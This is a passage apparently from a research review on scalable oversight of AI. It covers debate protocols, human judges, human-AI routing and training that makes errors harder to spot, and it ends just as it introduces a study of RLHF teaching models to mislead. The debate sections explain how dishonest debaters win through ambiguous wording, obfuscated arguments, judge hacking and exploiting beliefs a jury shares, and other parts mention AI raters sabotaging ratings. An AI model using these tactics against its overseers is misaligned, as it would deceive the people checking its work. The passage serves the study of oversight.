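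More recent tests with people are small or report little detail. In a controlled study for *ExCritique* (2026), people using a visual tool for critiquing AI-written explanations found more faulty ones than people using a simpler tool. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish much, but the critique may have anchored everyone to the same view. Agreement among reviewers who have all read the same critique is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who have read the paper independently.

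Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used weaker AI models instead of people to judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own and instead summarised the critic's opinion.

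## Debate as a test of human judges

A critique gives the overseer one side's objections, while debate also includes the other side's reply and a response to that reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case.

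*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins because the first system has no answer. The traveller didn't need to think of the passport problem, only to judge whether the reply dealt with it. The debate leaves out many other considerations, such as the heat in Bali. But if both systems are skilled, the one arguing for Alaska would have raised the heat had it been a winning point.

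The method rests on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. To see why this might be true, suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong result for a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to check. The honest debater asks for the figure at the halfway point. If that figure is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half does. The honest debater then asks for the figure halfway through the faulty half, and keeps narrowing the search in this way. After about twenty questions, the two debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

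Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, this kind of debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though it may need a very long time. The proof assumes that the judge is a simple algorithm, so it doesn't show whether people can judge well enough. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the mistakes of those below it, but they described this as only an intuition.

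### When the judge cannot see the text

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested whether short debates help people answer reading-comprehension questions. People who knew a long story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story did no better with these arguments than without them, and adding a round of rebuttals didn't help. Extracts from the story did help, which suggests that the judges needed evidence more than arguments.

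In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let skilled human debaters argue for longer about stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy with a single adviser. Many of the remaining mistakes were avoidable. Some judges ended the debate after one round or as soon as they had changed their minds, and others missed a clear argument by the honest debater. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round or paying judges more for correct verdicts. They also found that the debaters had not made the best use of the story's evidence, so better debaters might raise accuracy further.

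*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. Human judges also did better than AI judges under every protocol. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as one would expect if persuasive skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

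A hidden text makes the test easier for debate in two ways. First, the judge's only handicap is missing information, which the debaters can supply. A judge who has not seen the story starts not far above chance, so a few well-chosen quotations can raise their score a lot. Second, software can confirm that a quotation really comes from the story, which gives the honest debater evidence that the other side cannot fake. An overseer of a highly capable AI may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. For this reason, Jiang, Chen and colleagues call a gap in information a "poor proxy" for a gap in ability in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). When Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

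### Judges who start with a false belief

In 2025 Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many people already have firm views. Their judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Overall, debate beat consultancy by 10%. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by 15.2%, but sceptical judges who had started out wrong improved by only 4.7%.

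Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people were likely to have weaker views, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and pictures of black holes. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after excluding, among others, those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither had a text that the judges couldn't see, so their advantage over the judges came from general knowledge and skill.

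Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable. After reading three rounds of debate, participants chose again.

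In the debate on this pair, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Carro and colleagues had required each debater to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement, so the dishonest debater had to deny that Concorde really worked. Without that rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only American policy. That argument might have been harder to refute.

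| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser (consultancy) | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

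Carro and colleagues emphasise that the share of people choosing the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate condition, a statistically significant increase. Of the 92 people in that condition, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose more than in debate, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

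Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Taken alone, the 57.6% is not reliably better than that, since a group of 92 people guessing would score at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six. Accuracy started low partly because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to hold the false general belief, and where one belief was too common, they randomly removed some of the people who held it. People who began with the false belief improved by 24 points and those who began with the true one by 9, so a group with fewer mistaken people would probably gain less. After the debate, those who began with the false belief were still right only 44% of the time.

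Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before any discussion. They improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, scores rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the final score is clearly above 50%. The debates seem to have helped, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

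It is less clear that debate works better than consultancy. A significant gain in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. The 57.6% after debate is 9 points higher than the 48.8% after consultancy, but the margin of error runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The two groups' gains differ by 19 points, which would happen by chance only about three times in a hundred. But the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve, and the result would probably not be significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Using all three debate groups does not make the difference significant either.

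Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the adviser defended the true and the false statement equally often. Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, which would probably have been much harder to beat. They also had other AI models choose between the same statements. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before reading any debate, so people could have scored over 30 percentage points higher by copying its answers than they did by reading debates.

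The questions also leave some doubt, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from sources such as NASA but had no specialists check them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well dispute. They also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. Their evidence is the 58.4% in the table's last row, but its margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance.

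AI judges had mixed results with the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The small models tended to favour whichever argument came first. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true or a false belief, debate tended to push it further towards that belief. This fits the idea that debate acts as an amplifier, although the human judges did not show this pattern.

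Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges were right only 49.2% of the time after a standard debate between stronger models on expert-level questions. The judges were right 62.1% of the time when the two models could change their answers and worked together to find exactly where they disagreed. But the researchers assume that both models are trying to be truthful, whereas debate is meant to help even when one of them is not.

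### How people won dishonestly

*Writeup* describes work at OpenAI in 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for a form of debate that would hold up against the most devious strategies they could think of. One person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong answer, and a third judged. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early debates, which had few rules, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

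Dishonest debaters often avoided scrutiny by dodging questions, pretending not to understand them or returning to the most persuasive part of their case. Barnes and colleagues therefore structured the debates more strictly. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's. The next round covered only one of the disputed objections, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim that remained at the end.

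Dishonest debaters could still win by using ambiguous words. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement of ice and air does not, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would cause a spill, but none occurs. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged step true. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick to a judge who already found the physics confusing.

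Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy does not know which step the honest debater will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the claim that the water spills over, and if it says yes, the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

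Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so cross-examining human debaters requires a substitute for the copy. One option is to go back to an earlier round whenever a debater seems to have changed their meaning, and have them commit to an answer before continuing. Another is to give each debater a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate and answers in their place. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried using partners when they reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice". AISI notes that more recent experiments with people, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used cross-examination. In its agenda, AISI asks researchers to test whether they can reproduce the benefit.

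### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination works if the honest debater knows where the other side's argument goes wrong. A follow-up, *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano, describes a dishonest strategy, the obfuscated argument, that removes this advantage. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps those are. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot show why.

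Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that computers can show is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that it has none below some chosen number and none above it. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks different from an honest proof. The arguments they built about physics were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

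To construct such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They then defend that claim in the same way, and repeat the process for each new claim. After enough rounds, they have probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones, and those claims together support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

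Suppose the finished argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater disputes a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100. Distrusting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because an honest expert who knows an answer from years of experience may need a very long chain of simple steps to justify it to a layperson. A dishonest opponent can then insist that one of the steps must be wrong without saying which. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defend a long argument and the other doubt it, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly look sound.

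Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address the problem. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. It cannot easily do this if neither debater knows where the flaw is, so a dishonest prover no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that nobody can find.

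The protocol requires that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain why with the example of an AI that defends a claim by saying that most papers in a field support it. If the AI says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim when at most half do, it must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it lists as supporting it. An opponent who checks one of those papers at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie, and ten random checks raise the chance to about 94%. But if the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong entry could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

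In Li and colleagues' own protocol, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses as soon as the opponent demonstrates its fragility. They prove that, for suitable problems, this rule makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average. However, an honest debater who has only a fragile argument also loses. The protocols keep obfuscated arguments from winning, but they don't give the judge a way to recognise the honest arguments that resemble them.

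These mathematical results do not show that people can use the protocols successfully. AISI said in its 2025 agenda that nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically, and it invited researchers to try it with human participants. It also called for experiments on stability, since nobody knows how much small changes in people's inputs would alter the results of such a protocol. Carro and colleagues used ordinary debates, with no cross-examination and no prover or estimator.

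### Judge hacking and juries

A protocol that narrows a debate to one small claim still depends on a person to judge that claim correctly. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call it judge hacking when debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors. Narrowing the debate may make this easier, because a dishonest debater needs only one route to a claim the judge will get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of claims could still decide most debates wrongly if a dishonest debater can steer them towards the other 1%.

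Carro and colleagues point out that their experiment does not test this danger. Their debaters argued about fixed statements and did not know what the judge believed, so the results show how well people judge on average, rather than against an opponent looking for their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment that trained AI debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

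Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries instead of single judges, because different people are less likely to share a weakness. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time. But a jury can do worse than a single judge when a claim appeals to a common prejudice. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

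Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting the existing answers of 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but had never voted together. By simple majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Carro and colleagues also weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, so that one person who was 95% confident could outvote two who were 40% and 45% confident. With this weighting, the groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any human protocol in the study.

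Weighting the votes raised the number of correct final verdicts only from 45 to 47 out of 72. The same groups voted before and after the debate, so most of the 19-point rise reflects what people learned from it. Voting itself may have added less, since the groups scored 65.3% and individuals scored roughly 59% after reading a debate. With only 72 groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some evidence supports taking confidence into account, because people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judgements met that threshold.

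Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, participants read a debate and then talked it over online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among participants who instead discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant. Among the AI judges, discussion improved accuracy in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, but not in panels made up of copies of one model.

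The make-up of the jury mattered more than how it reached its verdict. After the debate, the confidence-weighted vote was right 86% of the time when at least two of the three members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time when at least two had started with the false one. An AI system that had learned which false beliefs are widespread could choose arguments for which most members of most juries would start with the false belief.

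## Whether a person adds anything to the AI's own judgement

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges improved after reading a debate, but they would have scored far higher by copying Gemini 3 Flash. A developer deciding whether human overseers are worth employing needs to know how well the AI does without them.

A person and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than improving on the unaided person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over the better of the two "synergy". In the earlier worked example of 100 questions, the person improved from 50 to 72 with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 75, so there was no complementarity.

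That person was right on 10 questions that the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues call this share the opportunity, because choosing the person's answer would correct an AI error. The person was also wrong on 35 questions that the AI got right. This share is the risk, because choosing the person's answer would spoil a correct one. When a pair ends up with one partner's answer or the other's, its accuracy is:

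accuracy together = AI's accuracy + opportunity taken − risk incurred

The person kept their own answer on 4 of the 10 questions that only they had right and on 7 of the 35 that only the AI had right, which gives a score of 75 + 4 − 7 = 72. Someone who always knew which answer to choose would have scored 85, because at least one partner was right on 85 questions. Perfect choosing can add at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk to the better partner's score.

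Complementarity therefore requires that the person be right on some items where the AI is wrong, and that there be some way of knowing which items those are. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a gain can be guaranteed if people tend to be right where the AI errs. More often, the same questions are hard for both. In tests by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 22% of items, but the actual figure was 12.7%.

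*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI working together may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no verdict, which is what many overseers have to give.

### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23).

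The losses came from tasks where participants chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and most oversight consists of such decisions. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). That estimate rests on only 34 of the 370 results and is not reliably above zero, although the difference between decisions and creative work is statistically significant.

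The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was again 73% accurate but people scored only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who are often wrong also have more chances to replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones.

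These experiments mostly involved older systems that classified or predicted things, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. People working with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

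The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone. The shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Results were better where the person and the AI did different parts of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

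### Sending doubtful cases to people

In confidence-based routing, the AI settles the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

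The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct sentences than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but accuracy was 90.3% when they used the same cut-off with fresh human ratings in a later round.

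In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of work. Their 1,886 questions came from nine test sets covering long stories, graduate-level science, web research and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people took part, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered every question 20 times.

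Xu and colleagues left one test set out of the routing experiment because the AI scored 98% on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them. On those 952, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Xu and colleagues do not say which items this percentage covers, but their counts for each test set fit the 952 test questions and are too low for the whole collection. On that basis, people could have corrected the AI on about 85 questions, and perfect routing would have scored 77.8%. The actual rule gained about 4 questions, or 5% of the possible gain. Even this may be luck, since the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small a gain.

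The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the test questions it was least confident about, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 35.2%, so low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for both. On the three deception sets, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Perfect routing is also an unrealistic target, because its score includes people's lucky guesses. The deception questions were yes-or-no judgements of whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so tossing a coin would "correct" half of the AI's errors. In one set, which used transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their own task, people and the AI disagreed on 60% of the cases. This implies that people were right on about 14 of the AI's 27 errors, roughly what a coin would achieve. If those 14 correct answers were guesses,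 no routing rule could have identified them.

### A larger test on safety tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported results from 416 raters and 3,957 items chosen for relevance to safety, such as a household robot's potentially dangerous plans. They paired people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with Gemini 3 Flash, and fitted their routing rules on some items before testing them on others.

| Study | Items scored | People alone | AI alone | Best routing | Perfect routing |
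|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The figures for people come from majority or plurality votes, and the routing figures are for people without AI assistance. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three studies, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams would be.

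In the last row, routing added one of the twelve points it could have added to Sonnet's score. Shi and colleagues also looked at test sets separately, across 260 combinations of test set, AI model, type of assistance and confidence measure. Even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better partner, whether person or AI.

Web research was one of the more promising areas for human help. Routing raised Sonnet's accuracy there from 81% to 86%, and Xu and colleagues had also found a small gain on such questions. But Gemini alone scored 89% on the same items, so a developer using Sonnet would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by adding people.

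A second AI model is not always a good substitute for a person, though. Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, while doing the same with people and either model would have given at least 78.1%.

Xu and colleagues had hoped that the subject of a question would show whether a person or the AI should answer it. In their deception tests, people noticed an AI tutor trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into instructions for another model, which read each question and sent it to a person or to the AI. This method scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns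 had come from a small number of disagreements and did not hold on the new tasks.

### Helping people with the doubtful cases

People who receive the difficult cases could also get help from the AI. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

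Most of that gain was of little use for catching errors. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. With majority votes, the aid raised accuracy only from 35.2% to 38.5%, and it did not improve routing on the full test set.

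Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers in random order, without the AI's confidence, to avoid revealing which one it rated highest. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the human vote was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. On items that Sonnet got right, the vote was 7 points more accurate with the candidates. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without the candidates and 61.7% with them, so the overall figures alone would have hidden the loss of useful corrections. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

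Splitting a question into parts might preserve more of a person's own judgement. In a study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts and answered them. It passed the low-confidence parts, about one in five, to a person, then combined the answers into a final one. This raised the number of correct majority answers on web research from 9 to 11 out of 20. On story questions, the number rose from 6 to 10 out of 16, but the AI passed on almost none of the parts and scored 10 without any human help. On graduate-level science, the number fell from 6 to 1 out of 12.

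Splitting deception cases into separate questions led to wrong answers on all 17, whereas unaided people had been right on 9 and the AI on 14. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

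Shi and colleagues made the AI state the overall aim and explain how each part served it. Results on deception no longer fell sharply, but the AI often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the parts. Across all the tasks, people using this method were right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for people working alone.

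Jain and colleagues had more success by showing people evidence without the AI's opinion. On the 280 doubtful sentences, raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters, and 64% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

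Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the doubtful sentences were routed to people with this evidence, two points higher than when they were routed to people without it. Practice may explain some of that difference, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and many raters may have taken part in both. By the final round, individual raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them significantly, and an aid that included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

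### What changes as models improve

When an AI is more accurate, people have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they could wrongly change. Suppose people are right on 30% of the questions the AI gets wrong, and wrong on 30% of those it gets right.

| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Risk ÷ opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9% | 21% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3% | 27% | 9 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 29.7% | 99 |

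The last column shows how selective routing has to be. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a rule must send people the cases they would correct at more than nine times the rate at which it sends them the cases they would spoil. At 99%, the ratio must exceed 99, and even perfect routing would add only 0.3 points. People may also do worse on the errors that remain if these are the hardest ones.

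*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. In its model, complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI ability between those two points narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A person who knows something the AI cannot find out should therefore stay useful longer than one who searches the same web pages as the AI.

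The experiments do not show how far this process has gone. Shi and colleagues left out tasks that AI already did well, so the opportunity they found is probably larger than it would be on ordinary work. All three routing studies used models that were weaker than the best available by late 2026. Human performance can change too, as Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed for questions about human preferences, because people are by definition more accurate on them. This is true of a person's own preferences, but a paid rater usually has to judge what somebody else would want. In one of Shi and colleagues' test sets, raters guessed which of two chatbot replies another person had preferred. Their votes matched that person's choice 46% of the time, compared with 53% for Sonnet. Neither the raters nor Sonnet saw the earlier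 conversation, which may have explained the preference.

Jain and colleagues' other main reason for keeping people involved is that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. A person could then be worth having as an independent check even if they slightly lowered average accuracy. In all three studies, the AI's wrong verdicts were ordinary mistakes, so nobody has yet measured how often people would catch a rater trying to mislead them.

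## Errors that training makes harder to see

Training an AI system on people's ratings can make its mistakes harder to spot, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the training rewards mistakes that raters miss.

### Planted, natural and surviving errors

Planted errors are ones an experimenter inserts into good work. Natural errors are ones an AI system makes by itself. Surviving errors are natural errors that remain because raters did not notice them. These errors matter most for oversight, but nobody has a list of them to test people on.

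People will usually catch a smaller share of the errors that survive an earlier review than of the errors an experimenter plants, even before training has any effect. Suppose a system makes 100 easy errors, which a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 100 hard ones, which the reviewer has a 10% chance of catching. On average, the reviewer catches 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, leaving 10 easy and 90 hard. A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch only 18% of those. An experimenter who planted equal numbers of easy and hard errors would report a hit rate of 50%. The 18% assumes that both reviewers find the same errors hard, so a second reviewer with different knowledge might do better.

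In tests of CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble finding planted bugs than natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. But a rater had already caught each of the natural bugs, so the comparison left out the ones that raters miss.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) compared planted and natural errors using automatic checks instead of people. It studied a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers that fail its checks. The system withheld 70% to 100% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of answers that were wrong without tampering. The planted errors were the failures that the designers had built the checks to catch. The 43.7% figure is approximate because an AI model labeled which of the natural answers were wrong.

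The same doubt applies to planted errors in scientific papers. Litvak spread errors evenly across categories and suggests weighting the results by how common each type of error is in a random sample of real papers. That would help, but the counts would include only errors that somebody had found.

### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a system gives the right answer 60% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge approves 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 70% and 23% of the approved answers are wrong. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the judge approves 70% of them, but accuracy stays at 60%. The judge now approves 54 right answers and 28 wrong ones.

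| | Before training | Wrong answers become more convincing | More answers become right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Overall approval | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 23% | 34% | 8% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the last two columns apart. In the middle column, the judge's hit rate has fallen from 60% to 30% and d' (sensitivity) from about 1.5 to 0.8, although the judge has not changed.

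Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a formula for the gap between approval and accuracy:

approval − accuracy = (share of answers wrong × share of wrong answers approved) − (share of answers right × share of right answers rejected)

In the middle column, the gap is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 22 points. It can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, approval can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points. The overstatement can be largest on tasks where the system often fails.

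### The main experiment with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for real evaluators to see. They used two small language models that are now far behind the best systems.

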